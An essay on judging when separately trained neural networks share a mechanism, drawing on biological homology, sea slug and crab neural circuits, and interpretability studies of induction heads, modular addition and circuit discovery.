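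The same thing happens when biologists move from organs to the processes that build them. Brigandt gives the example of the gut, which is homologous in all vertebrates but forms from the roof of the embryonic gut cavity in sharks, from the floor in lampreys, and from both in amphibians. Even closely related species of frog can differ in whether the lens of the eye needs a signal from the developing optic cup. Evolution can replace the genes and processes behind an organ one at a time until few of the originals remain. Conversely, the gene *pax-6* helps build the eyes of both insects and vertebrates, although the two kinds of eye did not evolve from a common ancestral eye.

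Neuroscientists have an especially wide choice of levels. They can compare the genes, shapes, chemistry and connections of nerve cells, and these comparisons can give different answers. For instance, some sea slug species have the same neurons but different wiring. Researchers have also disagreed for decades about which part of the mammalian brain corresponds to the dorsal ventricular ridge, a large region of the bird forebrain. Its sensory connections resemble those of the mammalian neocortex, but studies of gene activity in embryos pointed to the region around the amygdala. Later genetic studies favoured the neocortex again.

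*On the hodological criterion for homology* (2015) argues that researchers who used genes to settle the question were looking at the wrong level. ("Hodological" refers to the pathways between nerve cells.) "Neocortex" names a structure made of many cells, and that structure is identified by its connections to the rest of the nervous system, so the test should compare connections. More generally, the paper recommends choosing the test that suits the level at which biologists define the part, rather than choosing the test that sounds most fundamental or accepting the result that most tests support.

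Researchers who claim that two networks share a mechanism should specify the level at which they are comparing them. A circuit is defined by its components and the connections between them, so two networks share a circuit only if those connections correspond. They can use the same algorithm even if the connections differ. For example, tiny transformers that solve one task with three different induction circuits have the same mechanism at the level of the algorithm but not at the level of the circuit. Similarly, bats and birds inherited their forelimbs from a common ancestor but evolved wings separately.

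### Comparative concepts

Linguists cannot rely on common ancestry, because most of the languages they compare have no demonstrated relationship. They also disagree about whether grammatical categories such as "dative" or "adjective" are the same in different languages. The linguist Martin Haspelmath argued in 2010 that they should stop looking for shared categories and instead distinguish two kinds of term.

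Each descriptive category belongs to one language. The Russian dative marks the person someone gives something to, but also the person who feels cold. Finnish has no case called the dative and marks the recipient with the allative, which also marks movement onto a surface. Each case is defined by the whole grammatical system of its language, so asking whether the two are really the same case is pointless.

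Comparative concepts are definitions that linguists create to compare languages. One might be "a case marker that a language uses for the recipient of verbs like 'give' but not for the thing given". The Russian dative and the Finnish allative both fit this definition, even though they differ in other ways. A comparative concept can be more or less useful but not true or false, although whether a particular language has something that fits it is a question of fact.

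Interpretability researchers use both kinds of term without always distinguishing them. A diagram of GPT-2's circuit that lists heads by layer and number is like a descriptive category. It may describe GPT-2 exactly, but the numbers don't identify the corresponding heads in other models. Trott points out that the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect the first head in layer 3 to have the same function in two networks, even if they differ only in their random seeds. The definition of an induction head by prefix matching and copying is a comparative concept, because anyone can apply it to any transformer.

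Haspelmath's distinction is worth adopting almost unchanged. It requires researchers to write down the definition before they look at the next model, and it keeps them from concluding that heads are alike in every respect because they all fit that definition. A head in one model may only match tokens, while a head in another has several other functions as well, as the Russian dative does.

### Five ways in which circuits can correspond

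Trott proposes five "axes of correspondence" along which two circuits might match. The axes are based on how neurophysiologists compare cells from different brains. The assessments of induction heads in the table below also use results from several other studies.

| Axis | What has to match | Evidence for induction heads |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | What the components do, such as how behaviour changes when someone removes them | Strong for small models |
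| Developmental | When the components form during training | Good, but only from a few model families |
| Positional | Which layer they occupy, in absolute terms or relative to the network's depth | Moderate for relative position, weak for exact layer |
| Relational | How they connect to other components | Strong for small attention-only models, incomplete for large ones |
| Configurational | Which region of the space of possible weights they occupy | None known |

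Trott considers function the only one of the five axes on which two mechanisms must match, and says that induction heads match on four. This is a fair summary of where to look, but the quality of the evidence varies.

*Function.* *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) tested eight small open models and found a head with a prefix-matching score between 0.87 and 0.98 in every one, compared with about 0.01 for a random head. Removing the top induction head, and comparing the loss of copying ability with the effect of removing each of 24 random heads, implicated induction heads causally. But removing the MLP block in the same layer, which processes each position separately, reduced copying as much or more. In the 70-million-weight Pythia model, the copying score fell by 2.16 without the MLP block and by 1.41 without the head. Induction heads therefore contribute to copying in all these models, but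 so do other components, and comparing only attention heads could miss differences in what those other components do.

*Development.* Trott cites several studies in which specialised circuits began to form after 2 to 10 billion tokens, which is also when induction appeared in Pythia and OLMo. Two heads that form in response to the same training examples have more in common than two that form at the same time, since similar timing could have a trivial cause, such as a shared training schedule. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) estimates which training examples most influenced a head. For induction heads, the most influential examples were largely the same across random seeds. Adding those examples to the training data also had a stronger effect than adding control text with the same repeated pairs and triples of words, so repetition alone does not explain their influence.

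*Position.* Induction heads tend to appear at similar relative depths in different models. Their exact layer is a less reliable way to match them across models, and the same may be true of other heads. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) studied how seeds of the smallest Pythia model learn to tell which meaning of an ambiguous word applies. The ability developed very similarly in all the seeds, but the attention heads most responsible for it were in different layers.

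*Relations.* Trott counts this relational match as true by definition, because an induction circuit consists of an induction head and a previous-token head. If it is true by definition, it cannot also be a discovery about a new model. In large models, where researchers identify induction heads only by function, the connection between the two heads is still an open question. Barez and colleagues note that the mechanism becomes more complex in larger models with more layers and MLPs, although it still works by matching and retrieving repeated tokens. So researchers need to trace the connections in each model before they claim a relational match.

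*Configuration.* In a footnote to *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, a blog post about the framework, Trott reports knowing of no research on this axis for induction heads. One obstacle is that different weights can produce identical behaviour. If the same rotation $R$ is applied to all of a head's query and key vectors, then $(Rq)\cdot(Rk) = q \cdot k$, so the head attends to the same places. A meaningful comparison would have to discount all such changes before asking whether two heads lie in the same region.

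One objection to the scheme is that two circuits that do the same thing should count as the same, regardless of when or where they formed. Trott replies that the other axes help describe how circuits differ, and that agreement along several of them makes it more likely that the circuits are the same. Whether matching function is enough depends on the claim. It is enough for predicting that a model can continue repeated text, but transferring an intervention from one model to another also requires the components to be connected in the same way.

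### When previous-token heads appear, and where

Trott's study of previous-token heads in Pythia tested the developmental and positional axes on a deliberately easy case. Attending to the previous token is about the simplest thing a head can do, and the networks were trained on the same data. If nothing had matched here, more complicated circuits would be unlikely to match either.

The networks read sentences from ten English stories of about 1,000 words each. For each head $h$ and a sentence of $n$ tokens, Trott computed

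$$R_h = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n} A_h(i, i-1),$$

where $A_h(i, i-1)$ is the share of attention that the head gives from token $i$ to the token just before it. A head with a score of 0.8 directs 80 per cent of its attention to the previous token, on average. Trott then followed the highest score in each network through training.

The heads appeared at around step 1,000 in networks of all sizes, and their curves were very similar. The average correlation between curves was 0.99 for two networks of the same size with different seeds and 0.95 for two networks of different sizes. Curves from networks of different sizes agreed more closely when both networks were large. The curves also rose more steeply in larger networks.

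These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because any two curves that start low, rise once and level off will be highly correlated. The shared timing of the rise is better evidence. But Pythia has no published checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000, so heads that formed a few hundred steps apart could appear to have formed at the same time.

Position was much less consistent. In the smallest networks, which have six layers, the strongest previous-token heads formed in layer 3 in some seeds and in layer 4 in others. Across sizes, the only regularities were some sign of a peak in the middle layers and a general tendency for later layers to attend less to the previous token. The findings on position also changed when Trott divided each head's attention to the previous token by its attention to the current token, although the findings on development did not. It would be safer to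 conclude that exact position is a poor criterion than to rely on any particular account of where the heads are.

Trott measured only attention, so the heads may not all have the same causal role. Later layers might not use what some heads copy. To find out, Trott would have had to remove the heads and measure how the networks' predictions changed.

### Testing equivalence without describing the mechanism

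All these comparisons require a description of the mechanism, which may take months to produce. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) offers a way to test whether two models share a mechanism before anyone knows what it is.

An interpretation here is a human-readable account of how a model does a task, and an implementation is any network that fits that account. Two interpretations are equivalent if they have the same implementations. This definition avoids comparing two circuits directly, which would be misleading because many circuits can implement one algorithm and one circuit can fit several descriptions.

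Nobody can list every implementation, so their algorithm, called Congruity, generates a sample:

1. In each model, find components that have no effect on the task, and alter or remove them. The resulting variants should still have the original mechanism.
2. Record the internal activity of the models and variants on the same inputs. Measure the distance between two networks by how badly a linear transformation of one network's activity predicts the other's.
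3. Check whether each model is closer to its own variant than to the other model.
4. Repeat with new variants and count.

A model's own variant should be closer only about half the time if the two models share a mechanism, and nearly always if they do not. The score is $1 - |2p - 1|$, where $p$ is the proportion of comparisons in which the model's own variant is closer. It is 1 when $p$ is one half, 0.5 when $p$ is three quarters, and 0 when the variant is always closer.

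Sun and Toneva first tested the method on transformers whose mechanisms they knew. They wrote six by hand to decide whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sorted the list and checked the result, and two looked for duplicates by counting. They then generated 100 variants of each transformer, all at least 96 per cent accurate. Variants of the same transformer had high scores when compared with each other. Pairs from different sorting transformers averaged 0.43, and pairs of a sorting and a counting transformer averaged 0.01. The score therefore distinguished transformers that gave the same answers by different methods, and it was lower when the methods differed more.

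Sun and Toneva then turned to naturally trained models. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", a language model should continue with "Mary". Earlier researchers had traced the circuits for this task by hand and found one circuit in two sizes of GPT-2 and a different one throughout the Pythia family. The congruity scores were consistent with these findings, averaging 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. Some pairs from different families had unexpectedly high scores, which Sun and Toneva could not fully explain.

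This is promising because it suggests that researchers could study a small Pythia model and apply the interpretation to one with 2.8 billion weights. However, GPT-2 and Pythia differ in training data and other respects as well as in this circuit, so a method that merely recognised model families would have given much the same result. A harder test would use networks with the same architecture and data but different circuits, ideally the tiny transformers with three possible induction circuits.

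The same score can also mean different things in different experiments. When Sun and Toneva compared GPT-2's general next-word prediction with its circuit for identifying parts of speech, the score was 0.48. That is higher than the average for two different sorting programs, even though predicting text and identifying parts of speech are different tasks. Researchers need known matches and known mismatches for each new task before they can interpret a score.

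Sun and Toneva also proved bounds that connect the distance between interpretations, $d_{\text{interp}}$, to the distance between internal activity, $d_{\text{repr}}$. In simplified form,

$$\frac{d_{\text{repr}} - e}{\lambda + 1} \;\le\; d_{\text{interp}} \;\le\; \kappa_1 + \kappa_2 + d_{\text{repr}} + e'.$$

The error terms $e$ and $e'$ grow if the two models give different outputs or if their recorded activity is a poor summary of their circuits. The number $\lambda$ is large if a small change in a circuit can cause a large change in activity. Each $\kappa$ is the greatest distance between two implementations of the same interpretation, so it is large for vague interpretations that fit many different networks.

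The lower bound means that very different activity is evidence of different mechanisms, provided that $\lambda$ and the errors are small. The upper bound means that similar activity is evidence of similar mechanisms only if the interpretations are specific enough to keep both values of $\kappa$ small. If the interpretations are vague, the bound allows two models with nearly identical activity to have very different mechanisms.

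The level of description therefore matters here, as it does for wings. If an interpretation specifies every detail of a circuit, it has only one implementation, and two models are equivalent only if they are identical. If it specifies only inputs and outputs, it fits every model that gives the right answers. In Congruity, researchers set the level by choosing which components to alter and how. They should report that choice along with the score, because calling two models "equivalent" without it is as incomplete as calling two wings "homologous" without adding "as forelimbs". A high score also does not identify the shared mechanism, so someone still has to interpret one of the models.

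### Sameness with and without a common ancestor

Two networks that start from different random weights have no common ancestor to inherit an attention head from, so by Fitch's definition their induction heads can at most be analogous, however closely they match. *Measuring Neural Network Similarity* (2026) suggests applying "homology" to architectures with a common design heritage, such as two versions of the image classifier ResNet, but concedes that networks do not inherit traits as species do. It also shows why a shared design is not enough to establish a shared mechanism, since one small network layout can compute AND, OR or XOR (whether both inputs are on, at least one is, or exactly one is), depending only on its weights.

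Interpretability researchers should therefore not define sameness by descent when they compare separately trained networks. They can use a comparative concept instead, as long as it specifies the function, the connections and the level of description. Before Darwin, biologists judged sameness without appealing to descent. Ramsey and Peterson report that there is still no consensus on what homology is, and *On the hodological criterion for homology* argues that biologists can establish that two parts are the same without first explaining why.

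Position, connection and development indicate homology in animals because inherited parts tend to keep their neighbours and grow in similar ways. They are still useful evidence in networks, but a match is informative only if different mechanisms would have been unlikely to produce it. For example, an induction head that relies on a previous-token head has to be in a later layer, so finding the two in that order adds no evidence once the connection is known. Remane's criterion of special quality helps here, because an odd detail that two networks share but the task does not require is better evidence of a common mechanism than a feature that any working solution would have.

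Patterson's conjunction test needs changing. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* describes many induction heads forming in parallel in one network, with effects that add up. A strict conjunction test would allow at most one of them to be the homologue of a given head in another network. But the heads are more like vertebrae, which are repeated parts of one body, so researchers should match the whole set in one network to the whole set in the other. The congruence test can't be used on separately trained networks, because they have no family tree to check a proposed match against.

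Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing network on new data, so the fine-tuned copy starts with all of its parent's weights. If the architecture stays the same, each attention head in the copy descends from one particular head in the parent, and descent can define which components are the same. Heads keep their numbers, and developers can record which model came from which instead of inferring it. They can also save as many intermediate checkpoints as they like.

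However, descent only establishes which head is which, not whether it still does the same thing. The bones of the old jaw joint are still the same bones in a mammal's ear, but they are no longer used for chewing. Within single training runs of Pythia, OLMo and OLMoE, some of the dominant induction heads later lost the induction pattern, so they were the same heads by descent but no longer induction heads. A researcher who has found a circuit in a base model therefore knows exactly where to look for it in a fine-tuned copy, but still has to test whether it works the same way.

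## Showing the mechanism in each system

Two species can inherit the same nerve cells and behave alike, yet produce the behaviour with different circuits. Neuroscientists found this out by experimenting on each species separately. Similarly, a fine-tuned model may use its parent's attention heads differently, so a claim that several networks share a mechanism needs evidence from experiments on each network.

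### Sea slugs that swim alike

The sea slugs *Melibe leonina* and *Dendronotus iris* both swim by bending their bodies left and right, taking about three seconds per cycle. In each species, a few neurons in the brain produce the rhythm, forming a circuit called a central pattern generator. Researchers use a neuron's anatomy, chemistry and electrical behaviour to recognise it from one animal to the next and to find the corresponding neuron in other species. *Homology and Homoplasy of Swimming Behaviors and Neural Circuits in the Nudipleura* (Newcomb, Sakurai and colleagues, 2013) uses these traits to compare the circuits cell by cell.

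Both rhythms depend on neurons on the left and right sides of the brain that inhibit each other. The two sides fire alternately. But the three pairs of neurons involved, Si1, Si2 and Si3, are connected differently in the two species. The table combines the comparison by Newcomb and colleagues with later findings summarised in *Command neuron for a half-center oscillator* (Sakurai, 2019).

| Neuron | In *Melibe* | In *Dendronotus* |
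|---|---|---|
| Si1 | Inhibits Si1 and Si2 on the other side and helps generate the rhythm | Does not inhibit the other side; starts the rhythm and speeds it up from outside the generator |
| Si2 | Inhibits Si1 and Si2 on the other side and helps generate the rhythm | Inhibits Si2 on the other side and helps generate the rhythm |
| Si3 | Fine-tunes a rhythm that other neurons make | Excites Si2 on the other side and helps generate the rhythm |

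*Artificial Synaptic Rewiring Demonstrates that Distinct Neural Circuit Configurations Underlie Homologous Behaviors* (Sakurai and Katz, 2017) tested whether these differences matter by applying curare, a drug that blocks the synapses (connections) from Si3 to other neurons in both species. In *Melibe* the bursts of firing became longer and the rhythm slowed, while in *Dendronotus* the bursting stopped. The same intervention had different effects in two animals whose normal swimming looks the same.

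This result alone does not show that the wiring is responsible, because curare might have affected the cells in some other way. Sakurai and Katz therefore used dynamic clamp, in which a computer reads a neuron's voltage, calculates the current a synapse would have supplied, and immediately injects it. When they replaced the blocked Si3 synapses with artificial ones, the original rhythm returned in both species, so the loss of those synapses had caused the change.

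Then, with the Si3 synapses in *Dendronotus* still blocked, the experimenters used artificial synapses to connect its neurons in the arrangement that generates the main rhythm in *Melibe*. The neurons began to burst again, much as *Melibe* neurons do under curare. The difference in wiring is therefore enough to explain why the two species respond differently to the drug. This is unusually good evidence because the experimenters removed a connection, restored it, and then built the other species' circuit from the same cells.

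Biologists have been less sure that the swimming itself is homologous. Newcomb and colleagues found no reports of swimming in about 97 per cent of nudibranchs, the group that includes both slugs. In one of the evolutionary histories they considered, left-right swimming evolved as many as seven times. Sakurai and Katz later relied on newer work on the family tree, which suggests that the two species' common ancestor probably swam this way. If it did, the wiring changed while the behaviour stayed the same; otherwise, the two lineages separately evolved similar swimming using the same inherited neurons. Either way, it would have been wrong to infer that the slugs have the same mechanism just because they swim alike and have the same neurons.

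Another sea slug, *Tritonia diomedea*, swims by bending up and down, and neurons called dorsal swim interneurons help generate its rhythm. Researchers have found the same neurons in ten genera, including slugs that don't swim at all. In *Melibe*, they don't fire in time with the swimming, although they can start it or briefly stop it. Finding the neuron in a new species is therefore weak evidence of what it does there, and the same is true of finding a previous-token head in a new model.

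### One rhythm from different settings

The sea slugs have different wiring. Crabs of a single species all produce the pyloric rhythm, which moves part of the stomach, with the same types of neuron, but the strengths of their currents and connections vary widely. The rhythm comes from a small circuit in the stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of nerve cells. One group of neurons sets the pace, and two types of follower neuron fire in turn.

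In 2004 Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder built computer models of this circuit. Bernard (2023), in *Brain's Best Kept Secret*, uses two of them to explain degeneracy. The two models have almost identical firing patterns but very different synapses and different amounts of the ion channels that let current into and out of each cell. For instance, a drug that blocks one kind of potassium channel might weaken the rhythm in the first model but do nothing in the second, which doesn't need that channel. Someone who recorded only the normal rhythm could not predict this difference.

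Real crabs vary in a similar way. *Differential resilience to perturbation of circuits with similar performance* (Marder, 2018), a conference talk, reports two- to sixfold variation in many of the quantities that matter for the circuit's activity. All the crabs still coped well with large changes in conditions such as temperature and acidity. Their differences became visible only under changes so extreme that the rhythm broke down. *Hidden synaptic differences in a neural circuit underlie differential behavioral susceptibility* (Sakurai, Tamvacakis and Katz, 2014) reports small differences between the circuits of individual *Tritonia* that did not affect normal swimming but did affect how well the animals swam after an injury to the nervous system.

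The crabs share a mechanism if the claim is about which types of neuron inhibit which, but not if it is about how much the rhythm depends on a particular channel. A neuroscientist can use the shared pattern of inhibition to explain why the neurons fire in a certain order. Predicting how a drug will affect an individual crab requires knowing how much its rhythm depends on the channel, which varies between crabs.

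Bernard also warns against averaging across such animals. Averaging across models can mislead in the same way. Suppose a researcher removes a set of heads from ten models and reports that copying accuracy fell by half on average. Every model may have lost half its accuracy, or five may have lost all of it and five none. In the second case, the average describes none of the models and hides the main finding, that they depend on different components. Researchers should therefore report the effect in each model.

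### Two ways to add on a clock face

Small networks can show the same kind of difference in full detail. Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock, where 9 + 5 gives 2 on a 12-hour face. In general, the answer is the remainder when $a + b$ is divided by some number $n$. With $n = 59$ there are only 3,481 possible questions, so a researcher can test a network on all of them. Two networks that answer every question correctly have identical input-output behaviour.

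Even so, they may compute the answers differently. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, by McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), sets out two methods that earlier researchers had found, called the clock and the pizza. Both place each number $k$ on a circle, at the angle $\theta_k = 2\pi k/n$. A clock network then adds the two angles to get

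$$(\cos(\theta_a + \theta_b),\ \sin(\theta_a + \theta_b)),$$

which is the position of the answer. A pizza network takes the average of the two points. By a standard identity, that average is

$$\cos\!\left(\frac{\theta_a - \theta_b}{2}\right)\left(\cos\frac{\theta_a + \theta_b}{2},\ \sin\frac{\theta_a + \theta_b}{2}\right).$$

The midpoint lies along the line at half the total angle, so later layers can recover the answer by doubling the midpoint's angle. For 9 + 5 on a 12-hour face, the clock method adds 270 and 150 degrees to get 420, which is the same as 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. The pizza method finds the midpoint between 9 and 5, which points toward 7 o'clock, or 210 degrees. Doubling that also gives 420.

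The first factor in the pizza formula shrinks as the two numbers get further apart on the circle. If they are exactly opposite, their midpoint is at the centre and has no direction, so it can't distinguish 9 + 3 from 10 + 4, although the answers are 0 and 2. Networks avoid this problem by using several circles, on which the numbers go round at different speeds, or frequencies, so a pair that is opposite on one circle need not be opposite on another. A researcher could use this weakness as a stress test by removing all the frequencies but one. A pizza network should then do worst on pairs that are far apart on the remaining circle, while a clock network should not.

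Researchers first hoped that one algorithm would cover all such tasks. Bilal Chughtai and colleagues proposed in 2023 that networks solve them by treating each element as a linear operation, such as a rotation, and applying these operations in sequence. They applied this account to modular addition and to reorderings of a list, which are both mathematical groups. In Barez and colleagues' terms, this was a case for weak universality. But Dashiell Stander and colleagues then studied networks trained on reorderings under identical conditions and concluded that the networks used a different method. Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found the pizza method in modular addition, sometimes alongside the clock method in the same network. McCracken and colleagues write that by this point the universality hypothesis "appeared untenable".

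McCracken and colleagues then proposed a more abstract algorithm that covers both the clock and the pizza. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us find a number from its remainders. The sum of 9 and 5 on a 12-hour face, for example, leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, so it is 2, 5, 8 or 11. It also leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, so it is 2, 6 or 10. Only 2 is in both lists. Mathematicians call such lists cosets. If $n$ is a prime number, there are no useful exact cosets, but a network can use approximate ones, which are sets of numbers close together on one of its circles. Each frequency narrows the answer down to a different approximate coset, and the correct answer is the number these cosets have in common.

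For a network with frequencies $f_1, \dots, f_m$, McCracken and colleagues model the score of each possible answer $k$ as

$$h(k) = \sum_{\ell=1}^{m} \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi f_\ell}{n}(k - a - b)\right).$$

For the correct answer, every term equals 1 and the score is $m$, while for a wrong answer the terms usually differ and partly cancel. McCracken and colleagues proved that the number of frequencies needed for a clear gap between right and wrong answers grows only with the logarithm of $n$. In trained clock, pizza and attention-free networks, they found that the number of frequencies closely followed a logarithmic curve as $n$ increased. They also fitted simple waves to the neurons of networks with one to four layers, then replaced the neurons with those waves. Under a wide range of training settings, this did not reduce accuracy, although the deeper layers of transformers also needed a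 second kind of wave.

The replacement test is good evidence that these networks have something in common. But clocks and pizzas compute the shared approximate-coset algorithm differently, and anyone who wants to predict what happens when a network loses a frequency still needs to know which one it is. Finding the cosets is also not further evidence once someone has found the waves, because McCracken and colleagues proved that a neuron whose input follows a simple wave will be active only on an approximate coset.

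Even the abstract claim has limits. Attention-free networks with one hidden layer learn roughly $n/2$ frequencies, rather than a handful, when they have no trainable embedding (the table that turns each number into a vector). McCracken and colleagues can produce this difference at will but do not know why it occurs. They conjecture that networks trained on other groups will also use approximate cosets, but they tested only modular addition and relied on Stander and colleagues for evidence on reorderings. Two teams had already explained similar networks in incompatible ways, so it is sensible to treat the wider claim as a hypothesis.

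### Different circuits that do the same work

In modular addition, identical behaviour hid different methods. The opposite mistake is to conclude that mechanisms differ because their circuit diagrams do. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily this could happen, using an automated circuit search called ACDC. ACDC starts with every connection between a model's components. It cuts each connection in turn by replacing its signal with the signal from a corrupted input. If the output hardly changes, it leaves that connection out of the circuit.

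The task was to copy a target word. A model read five words, the target, ten distracting words, and the first five words again, and then had to predict the target. Bayat Makou and colleagues drew the words from four bands, from rare to common in the training data, and added a fifth, mixed condition. They ran the search three times per condition on each of five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion weights, and obtained 75 circuits.

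In the largest model, two circuits from different bands shared on average only 37 per cent of their combined connections. In four of the five models, circuits for rarer words were consistently larger. A researcher who compared only the circuit diagrams might have concluded that the models copy rare and common words by different mechanisms.

However, two circuits from the same band in the largest model overlapped by only 38 per cent, so most of the difference came from the search itself. When several routes through a network work well enough, chance determines which ones the search keeps. These circuits also worked almost equally well on new data from their band. Connections found in only one band's circuits improved accuracy on other bands 81 to 97 per cent as much as on their own. In all but the smallest model, the connections found in at least three of the five conditions alone recovered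 99 per cent of the circuits' performance.

Bayat Makou and colleagues also swapped internal activity between inputs. They ran a model on a sequence from one band, replaced its activity at the last position with activity from a sequence in another band, and checked whether the model then predicted the second sequence's target. In the four larger models it did so at least 94 per cent of the time, and swaps within a band worked no better than swaps between bands.

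A test that finds no difference is informative only if it would have detected a difference that existed. To check whether their analysis could do so, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. One cue at the start of the prompt meant "copy the token that followed the current token earlier", and another meant "ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table". Seven transformers learned both rules. In six of those, removing attention heads damaged only the copying and removing MLP blocks damaged only the memorised answers, so the two rules depended on different components. Their analysis detected this difference in all six. Circuits for the two rules overlapped by 21 per cent, compared with 79 per cent for circuits from repeated searches on one rule, and connections specific to one rule did not help with the other.

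These controls make a large difference between rare and common words very unlikely, but a small one is still possible. The band-specific connections gave 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points more accuracy on their own band than on others. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this mostly to the way they cut connections, because the advantage vanished when they set the signals to zero instead. But setting signals to zero left the three largest models near chance, so an advantage could hardly have appeared there. The two rules in the control task also depended on entirely different kinds of components, so the control does not show that the analysis would detect a subtler difference.

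All these comparisons were between circuits from the same model, so they do not show that different models copy in the same way. However, they show that a researcher should search each model several times before concluding that two models have different circuits. If repeated searches of one model find circuits that differ as much as those from two models, the difference between the models is not evidence of different mechanisms.

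Researchers also have to test the circuits in the same way. Many studies keep all the outgoing connections of each component in the circuit, including those the search rejected. In the largest Pythia model, testing the connections common to all five conditions this way gave an accuracy 85 percentage points higher than keeping only those connections. If one team kept all the outgoing connections in GPT-2 and another kept only the circuit's selected connections in Pythia, their results would not be comparable.

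In the four larger models, the heads that attended to the answer as induction heads do were concentrated in the connections common to all conditions. Their weights also linked them to earlier previous-token heads more strongly than the weights of other heads in the same layers did. This supports the two-step induction mechanism in models much larger than those Elhage and colleagues analysed, although a strong link in the weights does not prove that the model relies on it.

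### What each kind of evidence supports

The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes three levels of causal question: which things are associated, what happens if we change something, and what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply these levels to interpretability, using a model's refusal of requests as their example.

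| Evidence | What it supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| Observation: certain activity in a layer goes with refusal | Researchers can predict refusal from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Intervention: changing the activity changes how often the model refuses | Changes here affect refusal under the conditions tested | This is the refusal mechanism, or the effect will hold for new kinds of prompt |
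| Counterfactual: on this prompt, a particular change would have led to refusal | The change would have worked in this case | The same change would work on other prompts |

Evidence at one level cannot by itself establish a claim at a higher one. Trott's measurements of previous-token attention, for instance, are observations, whereas removing the heads would be an intervention. Even if removing them lowered accuracy on average, that would not show that they are the only mechanism, because another route might be able to do the same job.

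A component is sufficient for a behaviour if restoring it brings the behaviour back in a damaged system, and necessary if removing it makes the behaviour fail in a healthy one. Researchers often conflate the two, and Joshi and colleagues recommend testing both. The curare experiments did this for the Si3 synapses in *Dendronotus*. Blocking the synapses stopped the rhythm, and replacing them restored it. In *Melibe*, the same synapses were necessary only for the rhythm's normal speed, not for the rhythm itself.

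A researcher can run a model on the same prompt with and without a particular head and, as long as nothing in the computation is random, compare the outcomes directly. This isn't possible with a crab, because nobody can return it to exactly the same moment and repeat that moment with one channel blocked. Joshi and colleagues think that counterfactual claims are mostly impossible to verify at present, but that seems too pessimistic for claims about a model's named components.

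Joshi and colleagues are right, however, that such a claim has to specify what else stays fixed. Suppose removing an induction head has no effect because backup heads take over. Holding the backup heads at their original activity measures what the removed head was contributing, while letting them respond measures whether the model can do without it. Both experiments are reasonable, and two models could match on one but not the other. Counterfactuals about concepts such as honesty are much harder, because nobody can be sure that an edit changes only the concept.

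Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers and found that roughly half used wording that readers could take to mean more than the method supports, such as "the circuit" for one of several possible circuits. This does not show that half the findings are wrong, because Joshi and colleagues judged claims partly by their verbs, and researchers may use a word like "encodes" loosely. But loose wording does more harm when a claim covers many models, since a reader may take "the circuit" to mean that each model has only one.

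### The same intervention in every model

Interpretability should adopt the norm behind the sea slug experiments almost unchanged. Researchers who claim that several systems share a mechanism should intervene on it in each one. If they carefully intervene on one model and only observe 29 others, they have intervention evidence for just one model, so the upper bound for 30 models does not apply.

For the claim that transformers continue repeated sequences using a previous-token head and an induction head, the test could go like this:

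1. Define both kinds of head, and say in advance which results would count as a match.
2. Find all the heads in each model that meet the definitions.
3. Remove the previous-token heads and check whether the induction heads still attend to the right token. If they do, the model may be using stored position numbers or some other method.
4. Give the induction heads the information that the previous-token heads would have supplied, and check whether copying recovers.
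5. Report the results for each model separately.

The fourth step is the counterpart of dynamic clamp. Removing a head can damage a model in many ways, but if restoring one specific piece of information repairs the damage, the loss of that information probably caused it.

Making an intervention the same across models takes some care. Removing three heads does much more damage to a model that has only three of the relevant kind than to one that has twenty, which may explain the weak result in OLMoE. Removing every head that meets the definition would be a fairer comparison. The removal method also matters, as the results with zeroed signals show, so researchers should use the same method in every model and preferably check the results with a second method.

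Stress tests should follow, because models that respond alike to a mild intervention may differ under a severe one, as the crabs did. For copying, a researcher could use rarer words, put more text between the repetitions, or remove more and more heads, and record where each model begins to fail. The stress has to stay below the level at which every model fails, because the models can't be usefully compared beyond it. Models that differ under stress may have the same circuit with connections of different strengths, like two crabs, or circuits with different connections, like the two sea slugs. Restoring or rewiring connections can help distinguish these cases.

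Research on models should not adopt neuroscience's tolerance for gaps, which comes from necessity. By 2013 neuroscientists had worked out the swimming circuits of only four sea slug species, although at least 60 are known to swim. One of the four, *Pleurobranchaea californica*, has two types of swimming neuron that nobody has found in *Tritonia* despite more than 40 years of recordings from the area where they should be. Newcomb and colleagues could not say whether *Tritonia* lacks these neurons or researchers have failed to recognise them. A model with public weights has no undiscovered components. The largest Pythia model in the copying study has 384 attention heads, and a researcher can remove each in turn.

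Even with complete access, researchers cannot test everything. Those 384 heads form 73,536 pairs and far more groups of three or four, so a search that removes one head at a time can miss heads that compensate for each other's removal. Finding circuits from scratch also takes a lot of compute. Bayat Makou and colleagues needed about 736 hours of GPU time for their full procedure on five fairly small models. Researchers can use much less by working out the circuit in one or two models and then testing its main predictions by intervention in all the others. If a company keeps a model's weights private, outside researchers cannot run these interventions, and they should claim only that the model behaves as if it had the mechanism.

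## Testing similarity against chance

Intervening on many models takes a lot of work. It is easier to record the activity of two networks on the same inputs and calculate how similar it is, but the resulting score is weaker evidence than an intervention. Two networks with nothing of interest in common can also score well above zero, so researchers need a null baseline, which is the score to expect from such networks. Without one, a similarity of 0.6 is hard to interpret, just as the rate at which two features of language occur together is hard to interpret without a base rate.

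### Two similarity scores

A layer turns each input into a vector of $d$ numbers, where $d$ is the layer's width. The layer's representation of $n$ inputs is a table of these vectors, with $n$ rows and $d$ columns. Most similarity scores compare relations between rows, such as which inputs have similar vectors. They don't compare the columns of two networks directly, because the third number in one network's vectors has no reason to correspond to the third number in another's.

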